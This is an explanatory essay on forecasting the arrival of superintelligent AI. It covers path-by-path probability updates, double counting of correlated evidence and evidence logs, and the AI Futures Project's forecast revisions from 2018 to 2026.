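A delay that affects every path lowers r too. If a worldwide pause stopped all progress towards ASI for three years, r would fall from 28% to 19.7% and the total to 42.9%.

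### How soon could a new method arrive?

Most of r depends on path B, a new kind of method. People have argued publicly about how soon such a method could succeed if language models can't reach AGI, let alone ASI, and their answers differ by a factor of hundreds.

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, argues for a short wait in *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026). He addresses people who say that AGI needs a new paradigm and must therefore be far away. In his view, this depends on how new the paradigm has to be. He lists the main discoveries that led to today's models:

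| Discovery | Date |
|---|---|
| Neural networks | 1950s |
| Multi-layer perceptron, an early network with several layers | 1967 |
| Modern deep learning | 2010 |
| Transformer, the design behind language models | 2017 |
| Chatbots trained on human feedback | 2022 |
| Models that reason step by step before answering | 2024 |

Alexander expects AGI to use neural networks, because the human brain is one, and probably deep learning too. He notes that Yann LeCun, a Turing Award-winning AI researcher, thinks the field went wrong with language models but that deep learning may be enough. Gary Marcus, another critic, expects AGI to combine deep learning with something else. In *Does AI really need a paradigm shift?*, part of an earlier exchange with Alexander, Marcus answered "Probably so". The missing discovery might then be about as big as the transformer or deep learning.

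To estimate the wait, Alexander uses Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb that whatever has lasted for some time will probably last about as long again. Here, what has lasted is the wait for the next big discovery. His figures fit the formula

chance of a discovery in the next x years = x / (t + x)

where t is the number of years since the last one. The transformer is nine years old, so there is a 50% chance of an equally big advance within nine years and a 25% chance within three. Deep learning is sixteen years old, which gives 25% within about five years. Alexander concludes that even people who insist on a new paradigm should put a 25% chance on its development in the next three to five years. That is about how long believers in language models expect AGI to take.

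The calculation uses very little information. It is the same as Davidson's formula for a series of failed years, with the first-year chance of success set to 100%. Setting the first-year chance of a transformer-sized advance to 10% instead lowers the chance of one in the next three years from 25% to 14%.

The result also depends heavily on which discovery one starts from. If AGI needs something as new as neural networks were about seventy years ago, the formula gives a 25% chance of that advance within 23 years. Over the nine years to the end of 2035, it gives 50% for an advance the size of the transformer, 36% for one the size of deep learning, and 11% for one the size of neural networks. Alexander gives reasons for thinking that AGI doesn't need an advance as large as neural networks, but the formula can't show whether it does.

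His own list contains a long gap, from the multi-layer perceptron in 1967 to the next discovery in 2010. Somebody who applied the formula in 1976, nine years into that gap, would have given even odds of the next discovery by 1985. The formula also allowed about a one in five chance that the wait would last until 2010 or later, so the gap doesn't refute it, but it does show how far off a forecast based on one interval can be.

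A more serious gap in the argument is that a new paradigm might not be enough to reach AGI. The formula estimates when the next advance as big as the transformer will come, but not whether that advance will be the last one needed. The people Alexander is addressing think that the transformer, itself a huge advance, was not enough.

Alexander does answer two other objections. One is that a new method would take years to develop, as the transformer took five years to become ChatGPT. He replies that researchers spent most of that time scaling up, and that the companies now have the computers. The other is that the easy discoveries may already have been made. He replies that fields attract more researchers as they grow, which tends to keep the time between advances roughly constant, and that AI research has grown unusually fast. He therefore expects the next paradigm to come sooner than Lindy's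 Law predicts.

Alexander also says that the leading companies won't risk pursuing new paradigms while language models keep improving, which weakens the second reply. If he is right, much of the growth in AI research has gone into A and done little for B. But then relatively few people have been looking for a successor to the transformer, so nine years without one is weak evidence that one is hard to find.

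The forecaster can use this argument to calculate r. Suppose a new paradigm needs three years of development, so that it must appear by the end of 2032, and has a 50% chance of being enough for ASI. The formula gives a 6 / 15 = 40% chance of an advance the size of the transformer by then, and halving that gives B a 20% chance when A fails. With C at 10%, r is 1 − 0.8 × 0.9 = 28%, which happens to match her original figure. Without the allowances for development time and for the paradigm not being enough, B has a 50% chance when A fails and r is 55%. The result therefore depends as much on these allowances, which she has to supply herself, as on the formula.

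Alexander's last argument, which does not use Lindy's Law, is that new paradigms have in the past let scaling continue once old ones stopped turning more computation into better results. If language models hit a wall, he expects a few months of confusion while companies try out existing proposals, and then progress at the old rate. If this very strong form of substitution holds, r is nearly as high as the chance that scaling would have succeeded without the wall, and a stall causes little more than a short delay.

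Today's money and computers make this more plausible than it would have been in 1967, after which the field took 43 years to reach the next item on his list. But the estimate of "a few months" depends on one of the existing proposals working at scale. People who expect a long wait deny that one will, and nobody can know in advance.

### From an obscure paper to AGI

*AGI by 2032 is extremely unlikely*, a forum post by Bouchard (October 2025), puts the chance of AGI within seven years at well under 0.1%. The post counts a system as AGI only if it can learn from as few examples as a person does. A commenter, NunoSempere, objected that AI could automate all human labour without meeting that requirement.

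Most of the post argues that language models will not scale to AGI. That is evidence about A, and some of it is out of date, since later models have done much better on long software tasks. Two sentences near the end concern r. Bouchard accepts that something better than language models will come eventually, but thinks that even if researchers discovered it soon, going from conception to working AGI in seven years would be extremely unlikely.

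Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who also doubts that language models lead to AGI, challenged this in the comments. He asked readers to imagine being told in 2018 that an approach to AI found in only a paper or two would, within seven years, attract hundreds of billions of dollars and pass PhD exams in every field. People would have called that absurd, but it is roughly what happened with language models. He added that a new approach could develop faster today because researchers have far more computation, better software and more people who know how to run large systems.

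Another commenter, titotal, replied that people had built much of this software for the present kind of AI, and that a new kind would probably have its own bottlenecks. Byrnes agreed that only some of the software would carry over, but pointed out that tools built for big data and cloud computing had later helped deep learning.

Bouchard had a good answer to the comparison with 2018, which was that language models were still not AGI after seven years of rapid progress. Even people who expect them to become AGI mostly think it will take at least another two years, for a total of nine or more. If language models are a dead end, their progress shows that a lot can happen in seven years, but not that seven years would be enough to reach AGI. The comparison therefore supports a chance well above 0.1%, but no particular figure.

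Bouchard also counted 41 years from the invention of backpropagation, the standard way to train neural networks, to AlexNet, the image-recognition system that made deep learning famous. LeCun published a plan for human-level AI in 2022 and said in 2024 that it would take at least a decade and probably much longer. Bouchard regards even that as a goal rather than a forecast. On the other side, Byrnes mentioned Wilbur Wright, who thought powered flight was 50 years away and achieved it two years later.

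Byrnes and Bouchard disagree partly because they count the years to ASI from different points. Byrnes wrote that they both expect far more than seven years between the *first* obscure paper on an approach and ASI, but he was talking about the time after the *last* obscure paper, when the approach becomes impressive enough for everyone to notice. Many little-known approaches have been in development for years or decades, and one of them may already be close to that point. Bouchard replied that this may be true but nobody can know.

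They also disagree about resources. Bouchard notes that most researchers can't afford to test new ideas if AGI needs as much computation as the brain, which by one common estimate is about as much as a top supercomputer provides. Funding for unusual ideas is also hard to get. Byrnes believes the brain uses much less computation than today's language models, though he calls this opinion controversial.

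The two estimates moved a little closer during the exchange. Byrnes suggested starting from about 50-50 for the seven-year journey, and later wrote that he would not have bothered to reply if the post had given "<20%" instead of "<0.1%". Bouchard answered that the 0.1% was for AGI by any route and that the post had given no number for the journey itself. Bouchard called the view an intuition and was reluctant to put a number on it. Three weeks later, *AI won't achieve general intelligence through scaling* (Bouchard, 2025) still put the probability of AGI before the end of 2032 at well under 1 in 1,000.

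The forecaster has to choose a number for r, because her total depends on it whether or not she writes it down. Suppose she thinks there is a 30% chance that the right idea will exist by the end of 2028, seven years before her deadline. If she gives that idea a 50% chance of leading to ASI in the time left, as Byrnes might, B has a 15% chance of succeeding when A fails. If she instead reads Bouchard's "extremely unlikely" as 1%, B has a 0.3% chance. For simplicity, she ignores ideas that come later, treats AGI and ASI as arriving together, and keeps C at 10%.

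| View of new methods | r | Total before the news | After a ratio of 1/3 for A | If A is closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bouchard's "extremely unlikely", read as 1% | 10% | 46% | 27% | 10% |
| Byrnes's 50-50 | 24% | 54% | 37% | 24% |
| Lindy's Law, with both allowances | 28% | 57% | 41% | 28% |
| Lindy's Law at face value | 55% | 73% | 63% | 55% |

The two middle rows give similar values from different arguments, but both depend on allowances the forecaster made up. An r between 20% and 30% seems reasonable for 2035. An r as low as 10% requires real confidence that no little-known approach is far along. An r of 55% would require the next big discovery to be sufficient for ASI and to need almost no time to develop.

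## Adding up evidence over time without counting it twice

Suppose two more findings are evidence against path A (present methods scaled up), each with a likelihood ratio of 1/3 for A, like the disappointing training runs. Assume for now that the three findings are independent, meaning that if the forecaster already knew whether A would produce ASI by the end of 2035, no finding would help her predict the others. After each finding she updates A and recalculates the total as before, keeping r, the chance of ASI without A, at 28%.

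She could instead keep a **running number**, a single total that she adjusts with each piece of news, without tracking the separate paths. The table compares her path-by-path total with two running numbers. For the first, she applies A's ratio of 1/3 to the total each time. For the second, she applies 0.53, which was the correct ratio for the total when the first finding came in. As before, the figures are invented.

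| Findings so far | Path A | Total, updated by path | Running number, ratio 1/3 | Running number, ratio 0.53 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 56.8% | 56.8% | 56.8% |
| One | 18.2% | 41.1% | 30.5% | 41.1% |
| Two | 6.9% | 33.0% | 12.7% | 27.0% |
| Three | 2.4% | 29.7% | 4.6% | 16.4% |

### Why the running number goes wrong

Using 1/3 for the total was already wrong after one finding, and the error grows each time she repeats it. The 0.53 column is more surprising because it starts with the right ratio but still ends 13 points too low.

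The ratio for the total depends on the probability that A delivers given that ASI arrives. That probability starts at 70% and falls to 44% after one finding and 21% after two, so the correct ratio for the total rises from 0.53 to 0.71 and then to 0.86. By the third finding, in most of the futures where she still expects ASI, only B (a new kind of method) or C (any other route) delivers, and bad news about A is not evidence against those futures.

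The updated total never drops below 28%, however many findings of this kind arrive, as long as they bear on A alone. If the three findings had instead told against A, B and C in turn, each with a ratio of 1/3, the total would have fallen to 27.2%. Multiplying the odds of a single running total by 1/3 each time would give 4.6% in both cases, because that calculation leaves out which path each finding bears on.

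A running number can also drift when two pieces of news cancel out. Suppose one of the companies finds a bug in its training software, and its next run gives a ratio of 3 for A, which exactly undoes the first finding. Updating path by path returns the total to 56.8%. At the original probabilities, a ratio of 3 for A would have meant a ratio of 2.41 for the total. If the forecaster applies 2.41 after applying 0.53 for the bad news, she ends at 62.7%, even though the two findings cancel out. The right ratio by then was 1.88, because the bad news had made A a smaller part of the total.

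### Findings that overlap

The calculation so far assumed three independent findings. If all three turn out to be reports about the same training runs, she has one finding, and her total should be 41.1% instead of 29.7%.

Real findings often lie somewhere between these extremes. One way to handle partial overlap is to treat each finding as a noisy measurement of how well scaling works. Assume that the measurements centre on one value if A will deliver and on a lower value if it won't. Their errors follow a normal distribution with the same spread, and every pair of errors has the same correlation, c. Then n findings that each have a ratio L on their own have a combined ratio of L raised to the power

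effective count = n / (1 + (n − 1) × c)

The formula follows from how errors average out. The average of n independent errors has 1/n the variance of a single error. If the errors are correlated, averaging does not shrink the part they share, and the variance is (1 + (n − 1) × c) / n times that of a single error. In this model, the logarithm of the likelihood ratio is inversely proportional to the variance.

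| Correlation between errors | Effective count of three findings | Path A | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 2.4% | 29.7% |
| 0.25 | 2 | 6.9% | 33.0% |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 11.4% | 36.2% |
| 0.75 | 1.2 | 15.1% | 38.9% |
| 1 | 1 | 18.2% | 41.1% |

The correlation c is between the findings' errors, not the findings themselves. Several good tests of scaling will tend to agree because they measure the same thing, and that agreement is no reason to discount them. They overlap only if they could all be wrong for the same reason. If half the variance of each error comes from a shared source, such as the same training data, c is 0.5. The effective count then cannot exceed 2, and even a hundred such findings would leave the total at about 33%.

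Nobody can measure c for a handful of news stories, so the formula is mainly useful for seeing how much a guess about overlap matters. With only two or three findings, the forecaster can estimate the ratio for each later one directly, taking the earlier ones as given. Suppose a third company trained its model on much the same data as the first two. Knowing that their runs disappointed, she gives this one a 60% chance of disappointing if A delivers and an 80% chance if it doesn't. The ratio for the third run is then 0.75 instead of 1/3. The combined ratio is 0.25, which puts A at 14.3% and the total at 38.3%.

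### Correlation neglect

People often fail to allow for overlap, even after somebody has explained it to them. Enke and Zimmermann (2019), in *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*, paid participants, mostly students at the University of Bonn, to estimate how many items were in an imaginary container. Four computers each produced an independent guess that was right on average. Some participants saw the four guesses. Others saw the first computer's guess and three averages, each combining that guess with one of the others. Both groups had the same information, because anyone who knows the first guess can work out the other three from the averages.

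In one task the true number was 10 and the guesses were 12, 9, 10 and 0, which average 7.75. The participants with overlapping information saw 12 and its average with each of the other guesses, which gave 10.5, 11 and 6. Someone who averages these four numbers gets 9.88, because the first guess then has a weight of 62.5% instead of 25%. The median answer was 8 among people who saw the separate guesses and 9.1 among those who saw the averages.

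The main experiments had 234 participants, and the two kinds of information led to significantly different answers in nine of the ten tasks. In the basic version, people with overlapping information earned about €2.70 less, almost half of what participants typically earned for accuracy. When Enke and Zimmermann tripled the stakes, participants took longer but were just as biased. On a scale where 0 means fully correcting for the overlap and 1 means ignoring it, the median was 0.68 for overlapping information and 0.05 for separate guesses. Most people were near one end of the scale.

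The bias disappeared in a version with only two computers and one average, but it came back when the researchers added more messages without making the calculation harder, so the arithmetic was not the main obstacle. The bias shrank when participants alternated between separate and overlapping information and had to pay attention to which kind they were getting. A forecaster can give herself a similar prompt by writing down where each finding came from before deciding how much it should count.

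She is unlikely to learn the habit from experience alone. In the container example, the biased answer of 9.88 happened to be closer to the truth than the correct one. Enke and Zimmermann also ran an experimental market in which participants traded assets and saw their profits and losses after every round. Overlapping news still distorted prices, and the traders learned little. Prediction market prices may therefore contain some double counting.

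Forecasters can also give related evidence too little weight. Hossain and Okui (2019), in *Belief Formation Under Signal Correlation*, found that people give too much weight to moderately or strongly correlated signals but too little to weakly correlated ones. If three findings have errors with a correlation of only 0.1, they carry as much information as 2.5 independent findings. A forecaster who counts them as one because all three came from language models discards most of that information.

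### Seven reasons to expect AI sooner

A forecaster who gives many reasons for changing her mind may have fewer separate reasons than it seems. The Astral Codex Ten post *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* recounts that by 2022 Ajeya Cotra had moved her estimate for transformative AI from around 2050, in her biological-anchors forecast, to 2040. Her probability of its arriving by 2036 rose from 15% to 35%, an update she calculated as a likelihood ratio of about 3.

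Cotra gave seven main reasons for expecting AI sooner, along with some weaker reasons for expecting it later.

| Reason for an earlier date | What it mostly depends on |
|---|---|
| AI might only have to automate AI research, not all of science | A lower bar for "transformative" |
| The first such models may not need to learn new skills efficiently | The same lower bar |
| A much larger language model might be enough | Partly the same lower bar |
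| Deep learning had kept improving with scale | Models released since 2020 |
| Some benchmark scores had risen faster than forecasters expected | Models from the same period |
| Growing investment, and AI itself, could speed up research | An argument about how research responds to spending and automation |
| Computation in 2020 was nearly ten times cheaper than she had assumed | Corrected hardware figures |

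On this reading there are about four separate reasons. Giving each of the seven listed reasons a modest ratio of 1.5 would produce a combined ratio of 17, enough to raise a probability of 15% to 75%. Four reasons with the same ratio would raise it to only 47%. Cotra avoided this double counting because she judged the overall change first and then calculated the ratio it implied.

The lower bar also differs from the other reasons because it came from Cotra changing her mind about what AI would have to do to have a transformative effect, not from learning something new about the world. A forecaster who redefines the event in this way should estimate the new event's probability from scratch, because the likelihood ratios she chose for the old event may not apply to it.

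A forecast with many parts can still depend heavily on one source. Cotra relied mainly on one paper about image recognition to estimate how fast better algorithms were reducing the computation that AI needs. She assumed gains of about 30% a year, but Epoch AI later estimated about 200%. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* attributes most of the forecast's error to this estimate, made worse by several smaller errors in the same direction. Cotra had warned that she had spent the least time on this part. A list of her sources would have shown how much depended on that paper, but not that the paper would prove a poor guide.

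The question of overlap also arises in current forecasts. In its second-quarter update for 2026, the AI Futures Project hardly changed its dates but became somewhat more confident in them because it had improved its model and its evidence. The original model relied on METR's measurements of the length of coding tasks AI can complete. New evidence justifies extra confidence only to the extent that its errors are independent of errors in METR's measurements.

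### News she already expected

A forecaster can also count evidence twice by reacting to something she had already allowed for. Her 40% for A presumably assumes that language models will keep improving for a while. If she raises that figure every time a company releases a better model, she is counting the same improvement again.

Expected news should still have some effect. Suppose she gives next year's models a 96% chance of being clearly better if A delivers, and an 86% chance if it does not. Her overall probability of an improvement is then 90%. Her probability for A rises only from 40% to 42.7% if the improvement comes, and falls to 16% if it doesn't. The average of these two updated probabilities, weighted by how likely each outcome is, is still 40%.

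If the same thing happens four years in a row, with the same chances each time, A rises to 51%. She gives this a 67% chance at the outset, so she thinks her probability will probably rise. She still has no reason to raise it today, because the likely small rises balance a less likely large fall.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes a limit on such predictions. Nobody should think there is more than a 50% chance that a probability they hold will later double, or more than a 10% chance that it will grow tenfold. In general, the chance that it will grow by a factor of x can be at most 1/x. Suppose the forecaster puts B at 20% but thinks there is a 60% chance that she will one day put it at 40%. Those futures alone would contribute 0.6 × 40% = 24% to her average future estimate, which is more than the 20% she has now, so she should already have a higher figure.

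She can find a similar limit on falls from the probability that ASI does *not* arrive. That is now 43.2%, and it would be 72% if her total fell to 28%. The chance that her total will ever fall that far is therefore at most 43.2 / 72, or 60%.

Carlsmith's estimate of a different risk shows what to do when a change looks too big. In 2021 he put the chance of an existential catastrophe from misaligned AI by 2070 at 5%, and soon afterwards he more than doubled it. By his own rule, he should have thought in 2021 that such a large increase was less than 50% likely. He says new evidence might have justified the change, but he thinks the original figure was probably just too low. He had put the chance of sufficiently advanced AI systems being built by 2070 at 65%, so his 5% implied only about an 8% risk if they were built. When he considered how worried he would be if such systems existed, 8% seemed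 too low.

He advises people in this position to admit the mistake and correct the number rather than keep a bad estimate to stay consistent. The limits apply to someone whose current probability already reflects everything she expects to learn. If it does not, a large correction may be the most sensible response.

### When nothing happens

The forecaster's total should fall even in a year without news, because ASI has less time left to arrive before her deadline. If each path keeps the constant yearly rate of success from the earlier calculation, a year without ASI lowers A from 40% to 36.5%, B from 20% to 18.0% and C from 10% to 8.9%, so the total falls from 56.8% to 52.6%.

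The decline gets steeper as the deadline approaches. With no other evidence, the total would be 47.9% at the start of 2029, 31.1% at the start of 2032, and 8.9% at the start of 2035. A forecaster who stays at 57% throughout must therefore have either seen a good deal of favourable evidence or failed to adjust for the time that has passed.

These figures assume constant rates. If she thinks A cannot lead to superintelligence before 2030, three quiet years give her no reason to lower her probability for A. If she thinks 2027 is an unusually promising year for A, a quiet 2027 should lower that probability by more than 3.5 points.

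She can count the same evidence twice if she updates both on ASI not having arrived and on other expected evidence not having appeared. In an earlier example, B fell from 20% to 11% because researchers had not published a convincing demonstration by the end of 2030. Some of the futures this rules out are ones in which B would have delivered ASI before then, and she has already ruled those out because ASI has not arrived. She should therefore estimate the ratio for the missing demonstration using only the futures in which ASI has not yet arrived.

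### Should she "just update all the way"?

The forum post *Somewhat against "just update all the way"* discusses the advice that someone whose probability has risen slowly for years should stop making small changes and jump to where the trend is heading. This advice seems to follow from the rule that a present belief should equal the average of one's expected future beliefs. Under that rule, someone who can see that she will end up at 90% should move to 90% now.

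The advice is sound when she can name the one reason her estimate was low and that reason no longer holds. Suppose she kept A low only because she believed that language models could not carry out long projects. If they then do so reliably, she should raise A by the full amount that belief had lowered it, without waiting for five more demonstrations.

But a steady trend is not always a mistake. *Somewhat against “just update all the way”* considers someone who believes that AI will cause a catastrophe unless researchers find a way to make it safe. Each month without a solution raises her probability of catastrophe slightly, and a convincing solution would lower it a lot, so it can climb for years even if she reasons correctly. A commenter on the post recalls prediction markets on whether a leader such as Vladimir Putin would be assassinated by a certain date, where the probability fell steadily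 as the date approached.

Another reader's stronger objection was that a trend may come from counting the same evidence repeatedly. Suppose people announce one after another that they now believe a claim, but they have all seen the same evidence. Each announcement is a reason to take the claim a little more seriously, but someone who reacts to all of them can easily raise her probability too much. She would then have to undo some of her updates, and following the trend would take her further from the right answer.

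For example, five researchers say over a year that they expect ASI sooner than they used to, and the forecaster gives each statement a ratio of 1.5 for A. This raises A from 40% to 84% and the total to 88%. Then she discovers that all five were reacting to the same unpublished demonstration. She sees it herself and gives it a ratio of 2, which replaces the five earlier ratios, so A should be 57% and the total 69%. If she had extrapolated the trend in her estimates, she would be close to 100% by now.

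To find out which of these situations she is in, she has to look at the separate pieces of evidence behind the trend, because she can't tell from its shape. She can do this only if she has kept a record of each piece.

### What the record should contain

An **evidence log** is a dated record of each piece of evidence, its source, the paths it bears on and its likelihood ratio for each path. Recording only the new probability after each piece of news can make the final answer depend on the order in which the news arrived.

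Suppose A is at 40%. One report, taken alone, would lower it to 25%, and another would raise it to 50%. The first report therefore has a likelihood ratio of 0.5 and the second a ratio of 1.5. Their product is 0.75, and multiplying the odds of A by that puts A at 33.3%, whichever report the forecaster reads first. If she instead adopts each report's figure as her new probability, she ends at whichever figure she read last.

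Philosophers have discussed the same problem for Jeffrey's rule, the method for updating on uncertain evidence. *Uncertain Evidence in Probabilistic Models and Stochastic Simulators* (2022) notes that applying the rule to two pieces of evidence can give different results depending on their order, as Diaconis and Zabell pointed out in 1982. As a possible remedy, it suggests combining conflicting pieces of evidence before updating.

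Wagner, in *Probability Kinematics and Commutativity* (published online in 2022), argues that the problem has caused needless concern. Two people who learn the same thing from different starting probabilities should multiply their odds by the same factor, and so end with different probabilities. This factor, the new odds divided by the old, is called the *Bayes factor*. If we describe what each person learns by its Bayes factor, the order of the updates doesn't affect the final probability. When a person becomes certain of the evidence, the Bayes factor is the likelihood ratio.

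For the same reason, the forecaster should convert other people's statements into ratios before she enters them. Ryan Greenblatt wrote in his Redwood Research post that full automation of AI research in under three years now looked roughly half as likely. Halving a probability of 10% multiplies the odds by 0.47, but halving a probability of 50% multiplies them by 0.33.

The ratios should also be for the paths rather than for the total. Bad news with a ratio of 1/3 for A had a ratio of 0.53, 0.71 or 0.86 for the total, depending on the earlier evidence. If she changed one early entry, she would have to recalculate every later ratio for the total, but not the ratios for A.

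### Keeping the log

This is what the log might look like at the end of 2027, again with invented entries:

| Date | Evidence | Source group | Path | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | Two leading companies' largest training runs disappoint | Large training runs | A | 0.333 |
| May | A third company's run disappoints; it used much the same data | Large training runs | A | 0.75, given the March results |
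| June | A newspaper publishes a long article about the March runs | Large training runs | A | 1 |
| September | A small model of a new kind learns from far less data | New designs | B | 1.5 |
| 31 December | ASI has not arrived | Calendar | A, B, C | 0.862, 0.878, 0.884 |

The forecaster first records what happened and where the information came from. She then groups the entry with any others that could be wrong for the same reason, such as a shared dataset, test or informant. The newspaper article gets a ratio of 1 because it adds nothing to the companies' own results. If it had reported that the companies had also cut their training short, its ratio would probably be above 1, because the disappointing results would then be weaker evidence.

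A year that passes without ASI can have a likelihood ratio like any other evidence. With constant yearly rates, path A produces ASI in 2027 in about 14% of the futures in which it does so by 2035. The probability that 2027 passes without ASI from A is therefore 86.2% if A produces ASI by 2035, and 100% if it does not.

Next she multiplies each path's starting odds by its ratios. Path A falls from 40% to 12.6%, B rises from 20% to 24.8%, and C falls from 10% to 8.9%. The new figures for B and C give an r of 31.5%, and the total is

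12.6% + 87.4% × 31.5% = 40.1%

She writes this down with the date so she can check later whether her totals moved more than they should have. B now contributes more than A, so further bad news about language models will change her total less than it did in March.

Every few months she should rebuild the estimate from the starting figures of 40%, 20% and 10%, without using the last total. A forecaster with a computer model of AI progress can do this by running the model on all the evidence again. While rebuilding, she can correct a ratio that now looks wrong, or group two entries that turned out to share a source. For example, she had assigned a ratio of 0.86 for A to the METR trial in which AI slowed programmers down, and METR's later results were a reason to move that ratio closer to 1. With a log, she can change that one entry and recalculate. If she had kept only a running total, she would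 have to remember how much the trial had changed her estimate.

The starting figures may be wrong too. To test them, she can estimate each path afresh from everything she knows, before looking at the log's current figures. Suppose her fresh estimate for A is 25%, about twice the 12.6% in the log. She may have left favourable evidence out of the log, treated related findings as independent, or started with too low a figure. If she adopts 25%, she has to start a new log, because the fresh estimate already takes the disappointing training runs into account. Entering them again, with their combined ratio of 0.25, would count them twice and lower A to 7.7%.

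## How one team revised its forecast from 2018 to 2026

Eli Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project have published a list of their past median forecasts, in Kokotajlo's case back to 2018, with the reasons they wrote down or could remember. The list is close to an evidence log because it shows what changed their minds and by how much, though it has no likelihood ratios.

### The medians and the reasons for them

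Two milestones in these tables come before ASI. An *Automated Coder* (AC) exists when a leading AI company would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The *Superhuman AI Researcher* (SAR) milestone also requires AI to take over the rest of the research. "AGI" means Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) in the recent entries and has a looser meaning in the older ones.

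| Date | Lifland's milestone | Median | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Transformative AI | 2060 | He suspected that people in AI were biased towards early dates |
| July 2022 | AGI | About 2050 | AI had beaten his forecasts on two tests, MATH and MMLU |
| January 2024 | AGI | 2038 | Forgotten; probably faster progress than expected |
| Mid-2024 | AGI | 2035 | Forgotten; perhaps time spent with people who expected AGI sooner |
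| December 2024 | AGI | 2032 | Early versions of the team's model; high scores on RE-Bench, a test of AI research tasks |
| April 2025 | AGI | 2031 | Two versions of the model, which put superhuman coding in 2027 and 2028 |
| July 2025 | AGI | 2033 | Corrections to the model; the trial in which AI slowed programmers down |
| November 2025 | AGI | 2035 | Intermediate results from a new model |
| August 2026 | AC | January 2030 | The new model, adjusted for its possible mistakes |
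| November 2026 | SAR | 2027, previously about 2030 | Mainly METR's report on Anthropic |

| Date | Kokotajlo's milestone | Median | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Human-level AI | About 2070, inferred from 30% by 2040 | None |
| Early 2020 | Human-level AI | About 2050, inferred from 40% by 2040 | None |
| November 2020 | Point of no return | 2030 | None |
| August 2021 | AGI | 2029 | None |
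| December 2022 | AGI | 2027 | None, but he had just joined OpenAI |
| February 2025 | AGI | 2028 | An argument about the gaps between benchmark scores and real work |
| August 2025 | AGI | End of 2029 | A conversation with Ryan Greenblatt |
| November 2025 | AGI | About 2030 | Progress was slower than in *AI 2027* |
| January 2026 | AGI | December 2030 | The new model |
| August 2026 | AC | November 2027 | Three ways of setting the model gave similar dates |
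| November 2026 | SAR | 2027, previously the end of 2028 | Mainly METR's report on Anthropic |

Only entries for the same milestone are comparable. Kokotajlo's January 2026 median of December 2030 was for AGI, and his August median of November 2027 was for AC, which should come earlier. The three-year gap between them is therefore partly a difference in milestone. According to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, his AC median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in the first months of the year, and Lifland's moved by a similar amount. By August, Kokotajlo's AC median was about two years earlier than it had been in January.

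Several newspapers made a different mistake when they reported that the team had pushed its forecast back. They compared the new medians with 2027, the year of the intelligence explosion in the scenario *AI 2027*. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* had explained in April 2025 that 2027 was Kokotajlo's *mode*, the single most likely year, and that his median was already 2028. The mode and median can be far apart when a forecast has a long tail. Lifland's August forecast for AC, for example, gives a 10% chance by June 2027, 50% by January 2030, and 90% by October 2070.

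A reader in the forum thread *It looks like AI 2027 was posted on April 3rd, 2025?* questioned whether 2027 was really the mode, the single most likely year. As he understood it, the team had built the scenario by repeatedly asking what was most likely to happen next. If long delays are more common than early finishes, that method gives too early a date. Suppose each of three steps has a 40% chance of taking one year, a 30% chance of taking two and a 30% chance of taking three. Adding up the most likely length of each step gives three years, but the chance that all three steps take one year is only 6.4%, and the most likely total is five years.

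### Evidence and corrections

The changes have different causes. In July 2022, Lifland got new evidence about AI, which had done better on two tests than he had forecast. In November 2025, he moved from 2033 to 2035 because his team had built a better forecasting model. This second change corrected a poor calculation and didn't reflect new evidence about AI.

A correction of that kind has no likelihood ratio. The forecaster has to remove the faulty calculation's contribution and run the improved one on all the evidence. Lifland's moves to 2032 and 2031 had rested partly on the old model, so correcting it in July 2025 partly undid them.

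The July entry also shows why a log needs a separate figure for each reason. Lifland gave two reasons for moving his median from 2031 to 2033, the corrected model and the developer trial, but didn't say how much each contributed. METR's later results were a reason to reverse the trial's contribution, but the published record doesn't show how much of the two-year shift that was.

In August 2026, the team changed the question it was forecasting. Its documents had implied that the forecasts allowed for government restrictions and similar delays, but some members had assumed there would be none. All members now forecast what happens if AI develops as fast as is technically feasible. A forecaster who had allowed for restrictions would get an earlier date from this change alone.

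### From a measurement to a date

The team's current model, the AI Futures Model, tracks *effective compute*, which combines the computation used in training with the efficiency of the software. To forecast AC, the team estimates how much effective compute AC requires and simulates when a company will have it. The simulation continues past AC, as AI does more of the research and so speeds up its own improvement.

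The team first based the requirement for AC on METR's *time horizon*, the length of coding task that AI can complete. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) describes two large weaknesses in this method. Nobody knows what time horizon would amount to AC, or whether any finite one would. People also disagree about how sharply the trend will curve upwards, and the assumed curve can greatly change the forecast date.

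In August they added two other ways to anchor the model. The one they prefer is *coding uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. An uplift of 1 means no help, so they assume that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially:

months until AC = doubling time × log₂((uplift at AC − 1) / (uplift now − 1))

Kokotajlo estimated an uplift of 2 now, an uplift of 20 at AC, and a doubling time of five months. With these figures, AC is 5 × log₂(19), or about 21 months, away, which puts it in May 2028. His published median of November 2027 came from the full model, in which the doubling time shortens as automation spreads.

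The forecast depends a good deal on the starting value for uplift. Kokotajlo treated 1.04 as roughly a lower bound for present uplift, because METR's second experiment with programmers had found gains that small, and starting there would put AC in 2030. For the doubling time, he relied partly on surveys in which Anthropic's staff estimated their uplift at 1.25 and, seven months later, at 4. Staff may well exaggerate, but if they exaggerate uplift minus 1 by the same factor each time, the error doesn't affect the growth rate.

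The other new anchor is revenue. In the team's data, the leading company's yearly revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines scores from many benchmarks. The team guesses how much a company would earn when it has just achieved AC, then uses this trend to infer the capability required. Each member chooses weights for the three anchors and adjusts the result by judgment. Lifland moves his AC date later because the model may contain unknown mistakes and training data may run short.

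### What METR found at Anthropic

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR staff examined how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. They saw internal benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of training computation and staff surveys, and they interviewed about 15 employees. They concluded in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though a true figure near 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them.

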